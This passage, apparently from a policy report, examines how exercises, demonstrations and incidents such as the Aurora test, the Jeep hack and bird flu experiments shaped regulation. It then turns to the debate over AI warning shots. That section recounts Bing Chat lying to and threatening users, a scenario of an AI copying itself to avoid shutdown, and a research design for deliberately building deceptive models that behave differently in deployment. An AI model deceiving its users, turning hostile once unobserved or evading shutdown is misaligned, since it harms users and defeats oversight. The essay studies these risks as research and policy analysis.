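People who run exercises can reasonably reply that an exercise may change no law or budget and still leave participants with draft plans and a better idea of whom to call. Madhu Beriwal, whose company ran Pam, told senators that the exercise had saved lives even though the planning was incomplete. She had an interest in saying so, and the lily pads are a weak example because a helicopter crew with a full load would presumably have flown to the nearest dry ground without a workshop.

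The influence of an exercise is easier to check in Britain's emergency legislation. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's plan of April 2017, which came out of Cygnus, included an influenza bill, and officials had finished a draft before COVID-19 appeared. In *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Secretariat note of 9 March 2020, Hammond and Sweeney (2020) wrote that this draft had "formed the basis" for the coronavirus bill, which they hoped to have in law by 31 March. The Health Foundation's *Coronavirus Act 2020* gives the date of royal assent as 25 March, 16 days after the note. The act ran to more than 300 pages, and it is hard to see how officials could have written it from scratch in that time.

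The act mattered less than its length suggests. England's lockdown regulations of 26 March rested on a 1984 public health law, as Sinclair points out, so they did not depend on the draft flu bill. Scotland and Northern Ireland used the new act for their lockdowns, according to the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020*. The act also let the government postpone elections, expand the health service and pay for schemes such as furlough, which covered the wages of people who could not work. Ministers announced furlough on 20 March, so the power to pay for it was presumably not in the draft.

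The exercise therefore probably saved the government some weeks of drafting when time was short, and it may have brought the lockdown forward in Scotland and Northern Ireland. A few lawyers could draft a bill, but the plans for extra capacity in hospitals and care homes also needed money and staff and were still unfinished when the virus arrived.

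## Power-grid, car and virus demonstrations, 2007 to 2017

A demonstration on a real machine or a living organism leaves officials less room for doubt than a hurricane or pandemic exercise, where they can always wonder whether the real event would follow the script. In 2007 government researchers wrecked a power generator with a computer attack. In 2011 two teams of virologists made a deadly bird flu virus spread between mammals. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a moving Jeep remotely. The responses ranged from a recall within three days to repairs that the power industry was still working on three and a half years later.

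### The Aurora generator test

Power companies use computers called control systems to monitor and operate much of their equipment. By 2007 they had connected many of these systems to office networks and the Internet. That March, researchers working for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a generator through a staged computer attack, in an experiment code-named Aurora.

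The experiment showed that a computer attack could physically break a large machine. Because the laboratory controlled both the attack and the target, the experiment did not test how easily an outsider could get that far inside a working power company. Officials told James Langevin, who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, that the same kind of attack could damage larger generators and cause long outages.

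Two bodies oversee the reliability of the American grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the government regulator, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the industry's self-regulatory body, which writes standards under FERC's supervision. On 21 June 2007 NERC sent power companies an advisory listing short-, medium- and long-term protective measures, all voluntary. NERC did not have a full list of addressees at the time, but its president told Congress the next year that it had since compiled contacts for all 1,800 owners, operators and users of the grid. NERC also surveyed companies on their progress, but asked only whether their plans were "complete", "in progress" or "not performing".

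CNN showed footage of the test in September. At a hearing on 17 October, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009), Langevin said he had reason to believe companies had not fully carried out the repairs. He and the subcommittee's senior Republican asked FERC to investigate.

Six days later, FERC gave notice that it would require companies to report what they had done, which facilities they had covered, and why they had left anything out. The industry worried mainly about confidentiality, since a central file of unrepaired weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker. To avoid further delay, FERC's staff set aside the compulsory survey and began interviewing companies that agreed to take part.

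By May 2008 the staff had held more than 20 interviews of six to eight hours each. FERC's chairman, Joseph Kelliher, described the results at a second hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security* (2008). No company had ignored the advisory, but there was "a broad range of compliance" because each had interpreted the threat and the remedies for itself. Every company asked for more information about how the attack worked and how to stop it. The companies were volunteers, so the rest of the industry may well have done worse.

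Langevin said one could not find a more disorganised response. He blamed press leaks, NERC's dismissive attitude, the industry's half-hearted repairs, and DHS's failure to supply enough technical detail to support its own test. Joseph McClelland, FERC's head of reliability, also told lawmakers that compliance was "not sufficient", Defense Daily reported.

In October 2010, NERC (2010) issued a new recommendation with engineering data that supplied the missing details. NERC still only recommended the repairs, but it now required companies to report their progress by 13 December and every six months until they finished.

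In January 2008, ten months after the Aurora test, FERC approved the grid's first mandatory cybersecurity standards, with more than 160 requirements. The test cannot have inspired them, because NERC had submitted them in August 2006, after about three years of work. Langevin and his colleagues did use Aurora to argue that the standards were too narrow. FERC ordered NERC to tighten them, for instance by removing a clause that let a company simply document its "acceptance of risk", but Kelliher did not connect those changes with the test.

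### Why FERC did not order the repairs

Kelliher argued that the law gave FERC the wrong tools. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, FERC could tell NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but it could not write one or amend NERC's proposal, only approve it or send it back. NERC's own procedure involved public drafts, comments, industry volunteers and a ballot that needed 75% of the votes. Congress had designed this arrangement after blackouts in the western states in 1996, when trees touched power lines. The procedure suits hazards such as trees, but its public drafts could show attackers where the grid is weak.

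Mandatory standards were slow and the quicker advisories were voluntary, so Kelliher asked Congress for the power to impose temporary standards whenever an intelligence or security agency found a national security threat to the grid.

Kelliher's testimony also shows that FERC had more power than it used, since it could have ordered NERC to submit a standard within 60 days. He thought this would still be too slow in an emergency and would publicise the weakness. That objection was fair in the first weeks after the secret test, but much weaker once CNN had shown the footage and the repairs had gone on for years.

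A mandatory rule would not have guaranteed repairs. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company serving 8.7 million people, already had to follow federal network security rules, but Congress's auditors found in 2008 that it had not properly protected its control systems.

### The Metcalf shooting

The closest real incident was a rifle attack rather than a cyberattack. Energy Policy Update (2014) recounts that on 16 April 2013 intense gunfire wrecked equipment at Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation in San Jose, California. The attack did not cause a major blackout.

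FERC took no immediate regulatory action, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. That changed after Jon Wellinghoff, FERC's former chairman, described the attack in detail in a series of press interviews in February 2014. Four senators wrote to FERC and NERC on 7 February. A month later, FERC used section 215 to order NERC to submit a physical security standard within 90 days (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Directs NERC to Develop Reliability Standards to Address Physical Security*, 2014). FERC's *Order No. 802* (2014) approved the standard on 20 November. It required owners of the most critical sites to identify them, assess the threats and carry out a protection plan, with an outside party checking each step.

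| | Aurora test | Metcalf shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Event | March 2007 | 16 April 2013 |
| National publicity | September 2007 (6 months later) | February 2014 (10 months) |
| First formal step by FERC | October 2007: proposes compulsory reports, later shelved (7 months) | 7 March 2014: orders a standard (nearly 11 months) |
| Binding requirement | October 2010: compulsory progress reports (43 months) | 20 November 2014: mandatory standard (19 months) |

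The shooting led to a binding rule in less than half the time the test took to produce compulsory paperwork. FERC had the same legal power in both cases, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. Kelliher expected the procedure to take years, but it took eight and a half months when FERC set a deadline.

Secrecy probably explains much of the difference. People already knew that bullets damage transformers, so officials could discuss walls and cameras in public without teaching an attacker much. The standard also covered only the most critical sites, and by 2014 FERC and NERC had several more years of practice at writing standards together.

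The shooting alone does not explain the policy change, since it changed no federal rule for ten months. Wellinghoff then acted as a policy entrepreneur, and his interviews brought about the change within a month. Had he kept quiet, regulators might have noted Metcalf and left it to the company concerned, as they had with other incidents.

### A recall without a victim

In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely through a weakness in its entertainment system. They had given their research to the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, in advance. The company prepared a software patch but left owners to download it from a website or ask a dealer for it, according to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*.

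The public demonstration brought action within days. The federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received the researchers' report on 20 July. Fiat Chrysler first responded to the news coverage with a blog post insisting that there had not been "a single real world incident" of the kind, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. On 22 July the mobile network blocked the long-distance route into the cars, and on 23 July the company filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles.

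The Jeep case is close to a controlled comparison. The flaw, the company and the patch were the same before and after 20 July, but afterwards the public had seen the takeover and the regulator had the report. *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) relayed a USA Today report that the recall came under government pressure. That fits the dates, although Fiat Chrysler maintained that it was acting "out of an abundance of caution".

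NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the regulator's file on the case, lists no complaints, crashes, injuries or deaths. It has one entry under "Other", the demonstration.

NHTSA could act on that one entry because the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 covers defects that create an unreasonable risk of accidents, even if no accident has happened. A manufacturer that finds such a defect must tell owners and repair the cars free of charge, and the regulator can order a recall if the company refuses. A flaw that lets a stranger work a car's controls easily fits this definition, although Congress did not have hacking in mind in 1966. FCA's recall letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, no longer mentions caution and states, in the words of the statute, that the company had decided that "a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists".

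The remedy was also cheap. Fiat Chrysler told NHTSA that blocking the mobile connection had removed the long-range danger at once, and it then mailed owners a USB stick with the new software. On 24 July NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked and whether the maker of the radios had sold similar units to other car companies. This is the top level on the scale of policy change, because the company was carrying out a binding duty and an official was checking it, although owners still had to plug in the stick.

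The demonstration had a strong effect, but only on American vehicles with two models of radio. General security rules for all new cars were a matter for Congress. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Security and Privacy in Your Car Act on 21 July 2015. The bill would have required federal agencies to write such rules, but it did not pass. Its sponsors must have drafted it before the demonstration became public, so a proposal was ready when publicity was probably at its most favourable. Perhaps the recall made a law seem less urgent, since there were no victims and a repair was already in the post.

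An earlier car demonstration had no such effect. In 2010 university researchers remotely took over a General Motors car. They told the company privately and did not name it in public, and GM took nearly five years to protect its cars fully. The same safety law applied throughout, and GM was solely responsible, as Fiat Chrysler was in 2015. But no customers or journalists were asking GM about the flaw.

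### The bird flu experiments

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu was known to have infected about 600 people since 2003 and killed nearly 60% of them. Almost all had caught it directly from birds. Virologists wanted to know whether it could spread efficiently between people and start a pandemic. That year, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

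The experiments were meant to reveal a danger in nature, but the research itself alarmed people because an altered virus might escape or someone might copy the work to make a weapon. Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the studies, pointed out that results in ferrets do not always carry over to humans (Fauci (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*). So the experiments were good evidence that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but weaker evidence that either team had made a human pandemic virus.

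Staff at Fauci's institute sent the two unpublished papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing them without the details that would let others repeat the work, but it had no legal power to enforce this. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this type of research for 60 days. They later extended the moratorium to a year.

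The board changed its mind at a meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing a security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish the other. On the first day of the meeting, the government released a four-page policy on "dual use research of concern", research that others could directly misuse to do serious harm. The policy required agencies to review any work they funded that involved one of 15 germs and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as those that make a germ spread more easily. If the agencies could not reduce the risk enough, they could ask the scientists to withhold details, or they could classify the work or stop funding it.

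The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) does not cite the experiments or any other event. Highly pathogenic bird flu comes first on its list of agents only because the list is alphabetical. Fauci told senators a month later that the government had formalised the policy "concurrent with" the attention to the two studies, a phrase that leaves open whether that attention prompted the policy. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a history by a RAND researcher (Epstein, 2025), describes the policy as the revival of a recommendation the advisory board had made in 2007.

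As with the Patriot Act, the experiments explain the policy's timing better than its content. The board's recommendation had waited five years, and the government adopted it less than four months after the board's first ruling on the papers. CIDRAP News' *US debuts life sciences dual-use research policy* (2012) reports that Congressman Jim Sensenbrenner had demanded to know why nobody had considered the risks until the studies were complete. He wanted an answer by 31 March, and the policy came out on 29 March.

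At first the policy had little effect. NIH had already checked its portfolio and found fewer than ten studies that needed further precautions. The policy also set no higher standard for research that might start a pandemic than for research with much smaller risks. The board itself was not satisfied, and a statement reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012) says further work is urgently needed on how to communicate such research responsibly.

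The experiments had a clearer effect in February 2013, when HHS, the federal health department, announced rules for funding work to make H5N1 spread between mammals through the air. A proposal had to meet seven criteria and pass a review above the level of the funding agency. One criterion was that the virus could arise through natural evolution, and another was that there was no safer way to answer the question. HHS had written the rules for the kind of experiment that Fouchier and Kawaoka had done, and the scientists waited for a draft before ending their moratorium. That August the department extended the rules to H7N9, another bird flu, which had begun killing people in China. The outbreak prompted this change, but officials only had to add a virus to an existing framework.

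### The laboratory accidents of 2014

In 2014 leading US government laboratories admitted to several accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead. Vials of smallpox virus were found that should have been destroyed or removed 35 years earlier. Workers had also contaminated cultures of a mild bird flu with deadly H5N1.

None of these accidents involved making a virus more dangerous. Yet on 17 October the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading between mammals through the air. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research, though the term can cover any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property.

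When the U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause, it cited "recent U.S. biosafety incidents" as the reason. NIH's notice to scientists, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), attributes the government's change of mind to accidents at government facilities. Questions and answers that the U.S. Government (2014) published in November give the same reason twice. None of the three documents mentions the 2011 experiments.

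The accidents make sense as a real cause of the decision to stop flu experiments. The danger of an altered virus depends on how much harm it would do if it escaped and on how likely it is to escape. The ferret experiments were relevant to the harm. Their defenders could reply that good laboratories do not let such viruses escape, but the accidents badly weakened that argument because they happened in laboratories that should have had the best procedures in the country. On their own, the accidents would have justified better labelling and a search of the freezers, and the government's first response, a "Safety Stand-Down" to review procedures, was roughly that. They became a reason to stop flu experiments because of the earlier controversy.

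After the accidents, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group linked them to the creation of potential pandemic germs, and urged a halt to that work until its risks and benefits had been credibly assessed. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to weigh in this way. The White House pause came with a formal study of risks and benefits, close to what the Cambridge Working Group had asked for.

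On 24 September 2014, after the accidents and three weeks before the pause, the White House issued a policy on how universities and other institutions should oversee dual use research. The policy was not a response to the accidents. Epstein points out that the government had published a draft in 2013, before they happened.

The pause stopped funding, whereas the 2012 policy had only called for a review. NIH at first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Officials expected to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but HHS did not lift it until December 2017. Under the new system, HHS had to review any proposal likely to create a germ capable of causing a pandemic, and it reviewed four proposals in the next seven years. In a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create such germs. Epstein concludes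 that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review.

### What made the strong cases strong

Four conditions favoured the Jeep demonstration: a regulator already had power over the defect, one company was responsible, the repair was a software update, and millions of people could watch the film. Because all four were present, the case cannot show which mattered most, but the other cases help to separate their effects.

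Public footage is the easiest factor to overrate, because it reliably gets attention but does not always lead to policy change. The film of the Aurora generator was shown on national television, and Congress held a hearing within weeks, but three years later the repairs were still voluntary. The bird flu experiments led to new rules on funding, although there was no film and, for months, no published paper. The Jeep footage also changed what the manufacturer did, probably because a regulator that could order a recall had seen it too. GM's slow repair suggests that such legal power may go unused when nobody outside the company is watching.

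Existing legal authority looks closest to a necessary condition for a demonstration to change policy quickly. NHTSA could compel a manufacturer to act, and HHS could decline to fund a scientist, without a vote in Congress. The car demonstration that moved a regulator to act in three days did not get a bill through Congress. But authority is not enough. FERC had authority under section 215 in 2007 and did not use it for Aurora. The Pentagon had complete authority over its own networks after Eligible Receiver, but took 18 months to put someone in charge of defending them.

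The outcome depends partly on how directly the authority can reach those who have to act. NHTSA dealt with one carmaker, and HHS with a small number of grant holders who depended on its money. FERC had to go through NERC, which had to reach 1,800 owners, operators and users with different equipment. There was no patch to send them, so each company had to work out what the advisory meant for its own machines.

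The power companies could not make the repairs well because the people who ran the Aurora test had withheld much of what they knew. Some secrecy was reasonable, since the same details could help an attacker, but it left the engineers without the technical explanation, even though the public had seen the alarming film. Miller and Valasek, by contrast, gave their research to the manufacturer and a written report to the regulator.

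Metcalf is the main counter-example to all this. Many companies owned critical sites, and protecting them took more than a software update, yet the shooting led to a mandatory standard. An incident can apparently overcome obstacles that stop a demonstration, though in this case it needed a former regulator to publicise it. The funding pause of 2014 is less of an exception, because the government had both the authority and a remedy that cost it nothing. (It was not free for the scientists whose work stopped.)

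Another drawback of acting under existing authority is that the next administration can use the same authority to start again. Such action is also limited to what the authority covers. The government's rules on dangerous virus research have only ever covered work connected with federal funding, because extending them to purely private laboratories would require new legislation or regulations. Interest in the rules revived after 2020 with the argument over whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. Epstein finds no definitive evidence either way. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the president ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

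The replacement policy came out on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) includes seven outcomes in its definition of that research. They match, nearly word for word, the seven kinds of experiment on the 2012 list, which then called only for a review.

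## The argument over AI warning shots, 2017 to 2026

AI safety researchers worry most about an AI system more capable than people that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that they can no longer stop. Researchers call such a system misaligned, and the work of preventing it alignment. This danger has no precedent, whereas hurricanes, epidemics and hackers all existed before anyone staged an exercise about them. People who take it seriously have long wondered what would persuade everyone else, and many expect a warning shot to do it. Since 2017 a fairly small group of writers has argued about whether one will come and whether it would help.

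### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) with a psychology experiment from 1968. Bibb Latané and John Darley gave students a questionnaire and let smoke into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. If the three students had each acted independently at the 75% rate, fewer than 2% of groups would have failed to react.

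The students had plenty of evidence of a fire, but each was trying not to look panicky and saw two other people looking calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would give warning signs but never set off a clear alarm. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Impressive results are also easy to explain away. When the computer Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, people mostly concluded that chess required less general intelligence than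 they had assumed. At a conference where eminent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers.

He added a gloomier principle, the "law of continued failure", by which a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit number will not become careful when thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) carried the essay's conclusion that people who wait to feel certain will act too late to help much, if they act at all.

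The essay was mainly about how anyone would know that AGI was near, whereas a warning shot is supposed to show that it is dangerous. Its argument about nearness has held up well. Yudkowsky expected sceptics to keep objecting that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about what that means. He was less right about people's embarrassment at raising the risk. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After that, nobody needed to feel foolish for mentioning the risk. But the statement included no policy, and Yudkowsky had warned that people also need to agree on what to do.

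If the smoke experiment is a good guide, the audience for a demonstration matters as much as the strength of the evidence. A restricted exercise like Cygnus can convince everyone who takes part, but outsiders don't know that the participants are convinced.

### Weaker systems first

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he granted that there may be no fire alarm and that the world might respond uselessly even if everyone agreed about the risk. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, but COVID-19 made him less confident.

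Christiano disagreed about how much people can learn before anyone builds an AI that could overpower humanity. He argued that developers train AI systems to do impressive things, so training works against any system that hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to cause trouble. Slightly less capable systems should therefore appear first, and researchers can study how those go wrong. He did not think this would force anyone to act. In his view, companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so the market will not make them solve it.

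Some optimists go further and expect any flaw that could cause a catastrophe to cause smaller failures first, which people will notice and fix. Critics compare an AI takeover to a mutiny. A crew may grow a little angrier and stronger every day, but the captain sees no small mutinies because sailors who expect to lose keep quiet. The optimists can accept that there may never be a failed takeover to serve as a warning, and still expect the same flaw to cause lesser misbehaviour.

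Small failures are also useful only if there is time to respond to them. Christiano calls AI progress slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* who had just spoken to him reported that Christiano now gives this only a 40% chance. If progress is faster than that, the gap between a small failure and a large one could be shorter than the 18 months the Pentagon took to put someone in charge of its network defence.

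### What counts as a warning shot

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes lied to its users and threatened them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

The writer Gwern Branwen thought the episode showed why there would be no warning shots. People had said they would worry about deceptive AI once it did something alarming but harmless, but when it did, they found it funny. Branwen argued that the term is circular, because people are promising to believe in a risk once something convinces them of it. An event that does serious harm is a disaster, so a warning shot must do little harm, and then anyone can dismiss it as a minor bug. Branwen also expected early attempts at manipulation to look clumsy, like a small child's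 threats. After each repair, people get used to the behaviour, and the next episode surprises them less.

The usual definition of a warning shot, an event that "makes a larger danger credible", is flawed because it includes the event's effect. Birkland's term "potential focusing event" avoids this problem. One proposed definition for AI instead requires that more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development, which makes a warning shot effective by definition.

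Naming the event beforehand avoids this circularity. A forecasting study involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock did roughly this with people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They said they would raise this to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% if a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Under Bayes' rule, these changes imply a likelihood ratio of about 10 for the test result and about 2.5 for the disasters.

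This is encouraging for people who stage demonstrations, because the sceptics gave more weight to a finding by evaluators than to mass death. But they were predicting their own reactions, and few people know how they would react to 100,000 deaths. Voters and legislators might also demand action after such a disaster without changing their estimate of the risk of extinction.

### COVID-19 as a practice run

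Nate Soares of MIRI thought the COVID-19 pandemic had already tested whether a warning shot would change policy. In early 2021 he had been telling people who worried about AI to practice by trying to make governments sensible about biological risk. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) reported the result as "approximately nothing". Governments still paid for research that made viruses more dangerous. Biological risk should have been easier to act on than AI, because a pandemic had just killed millions, the research was often publicly funded, and hardly anyone stood to lose money from a ban. With AI, the commercial pressure is enormous and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

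Readers objected that COVID-19 was only one example. One listed successes, including the response to September 11, Y2K computer repairs, American help in securing Soviet weapons, and asteroid tracking. In the last three, governments acted before the feared disaster. A British reader reported finding it easy to influence pandemic policy. Soares's defenders answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

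Another reader asked whether Soares would change his mind if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. The United States banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in July 2026, nearly four years after that question and more than six years after the pandemic began. "Approximately nothing" is therefore no longer a fair description, although the ban has gaps. For AI, the delay may matter more.

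The same discussion mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7% chance of some prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. ChatGPT came out the next month. By the following summer Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, were warning that AI could cause human extinction. ChatGPT had shown a very large number of people what AI could do while harming almost nobody.

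### The case for staging the danger

If waiting for an accident is so unpromising, showing people the danger looks like a better plan. For a demonstration to do the work of a disaster, three things have to be true:

1. Researchers can show the danger at small scale, before any system can do serious harm.
2. Decision-makers will accept what the researchers show them.
3. They will then act in time.

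The most detailed plan for meeting the first requirement came from a team at the AI company Anthropic. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) proposed deliberately building misaligned AI models. The name comes from biology, where researchers study disease in model organisms such as mice and fruit flies.

One of their designs tests for a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is free to do otherwise. Researchers instruct a language model to tell users that the AI hates them, and then train it to be helpful and harmless anyway. They label every conversation during training as training, then afterwards change the label to "deployment" to see whether the hostility returns. The model also writes its reasoning on an ungraded scratchpad, so training gives it no incentive to make that reasoning look innocent.

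Hubinger and colleagues wanted such models partly for science, since nobody can test a cure for deception without a deceptive model. They also wanted evidence. They expected to ask companies and governments for expensive things, such as a pause in building larger systems, and hoped for the kind of scientific consensus that led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. (They name hydrofluorocarbons as the culprits. Those were in fact among the replacements for the chemicals that did the damage.)

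A model organism is stronger evidence when researchers did less to produce the misbehaviour. At the weakest level, researchers train a model to misbehave and show that it can. At the next level, the behaviour appears under conditions chosen to encourage it, and above that, under ordinary training. The strongest result would be misbehaviour that appears even though the developers trained against it. The weakest kind provides almost no evidence about whether AI systems will become deceptive by themselves, because the experiment would probably have worked either way. It can still be strong evidence about whether standard safety training removes deception, because the researchers did not script how the model would respond to that training. Similarly, the Dark Winter exercise scripted an epidemic but left officials to decide how to respond.

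Hubinger and colleagues claimed that the work would make the world safer whether or not it succeeded. If misaligned models turned out to be hard to build, that would suggest alignment is easier than people feared. This inference is too simple because, as their own list of objections shows, researchers might also fail because current models are too weak or because a model is already deceptive enough to avoid the test. They also admitted that deliberately produced misalignment may work differently from accidental misalignment. A forum moderator who recommended *Model Organisms of Misalignment* to readers doubted that researchers would learn much about AI outside the lab from the early stages, but thought that they could from the later ones. A later reviewer judged the approach very fruitful.

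Researchers can probably demonstrate parts of the danger at small scale, but they cannot demonstrate all of it without a system able to defeat every safeguard, which they hope nobody builds.

### When is the evidence enough?

Decision-makers can accept that an experiment happened as described and still ask for more evidence. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

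Casper and colleagues think that demanding too much evidence before acting makes evidence harder to get. Companies disclose selectively, and researchers study what is easy to measure. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. Industries have also used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, 5 of whom had ties to AI companies that the article did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

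They propose distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Although ignorance may justify postponing a ban, it is a reason to move quickly on rules that produce information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

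This means a demonstration can be less persuasive and still lead to a change in policy. An official does not have to believe that AI could kill everyone to require a report the next time a chatbot threatens its users. But a government can collect information for years without acting on it. After the Aurora test, power companies had to file progress reports on repairs, but the repairs themselves remained voluntary.

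### Surprise, blame, backlash and a ready response

Writers on AI governance have listed the conditions an event must meet to lead to restraint. It must happen early enough, and be sudden and vivid enough that people notice. It must also surprise them, since an event they fully expected gives them no reason to reconsider. They must blame AI, rightly or wrongly, and the blame must turn into a backlash against developing more powerful AI. Somebody must also have a workable response ready, as in Kingdon's account of policy windows.

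Many plausible disasters fail at least one of these conditions. A pandemic designed with the help of AI would be vivid enough, but investigators still cannot agree on where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped would be harder. Hospitals and drug companies would also be using AI to fight the disease. AI's involvement in a cyberattack might be easier to show, but people have expected such attacks for years, and the natural response is to buy AI for defence. A military that sees AI-controlled drones win a battle will want its own.

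People can blame the wrong cause even when an AI system acts alone. Suppose a system that runs intensive care machines lets several thousand patients die because it calculates that this will minimise cost and suffering. One hospital reports a power cut and another a faulty software update. Lawyers offer explanations that favour their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has stopped following the story.

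A staged demonstration has an advantage over a real incident because the organisers know what caused the result and can publish a proposal the same day. But it is much less vivid. It can also produce the wrong reaction, since a convincing display of what AI can do may make a government want to get that capability first.

The effects of a nuclear accident depend heavily on what is already in place. About 140,000 people left their homes because of the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. It frightened people partly because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. Foreign governments asked for reports and sent observers, but signed no treaty. The radiation had not crossed a border, and Americans could fix the faults themselves.

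The explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, countries had negotiated two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them deal with it. The cause was plain and many countries had suffered. The International Atomic Energy Agency was also ready to do the work, with experts and lawyers whom both sides in the Cold War accepted.

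Severity alone does not explain the difference. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. Three Mile Island led the American nuclear industry to set up a body through which power companies inspected one another, and after Chernobyl that body became the model for a worldwide one. These few famous cases suggest conditions for policy change but do not prove them.

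The Chernobyl conventions also required very little of governments, which could promise to report accidents without giving up any reactors. An agreement to stop building more powerful AI would require governments to give up something they badly want and to trust their rivals to do the same.

### Why the cost of disaster might cancel out

A game-theory paper that first appeared in December 2025 turns this worry into algebra. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two countries racing to deploy AGI. The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of the prize, S the follower's share of it, π the chance that the AGI is safe, D the cost of disaster to each country and I the cost of deploying. Then:

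- The leader can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The follower can expect SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both lines contain (1 − π)D, because a disaster ruins both countries regardless of who caused it. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels this term, so the advantage of leading, (1 − 2S)πV − I, does not depend on how harmful a disaster would be.

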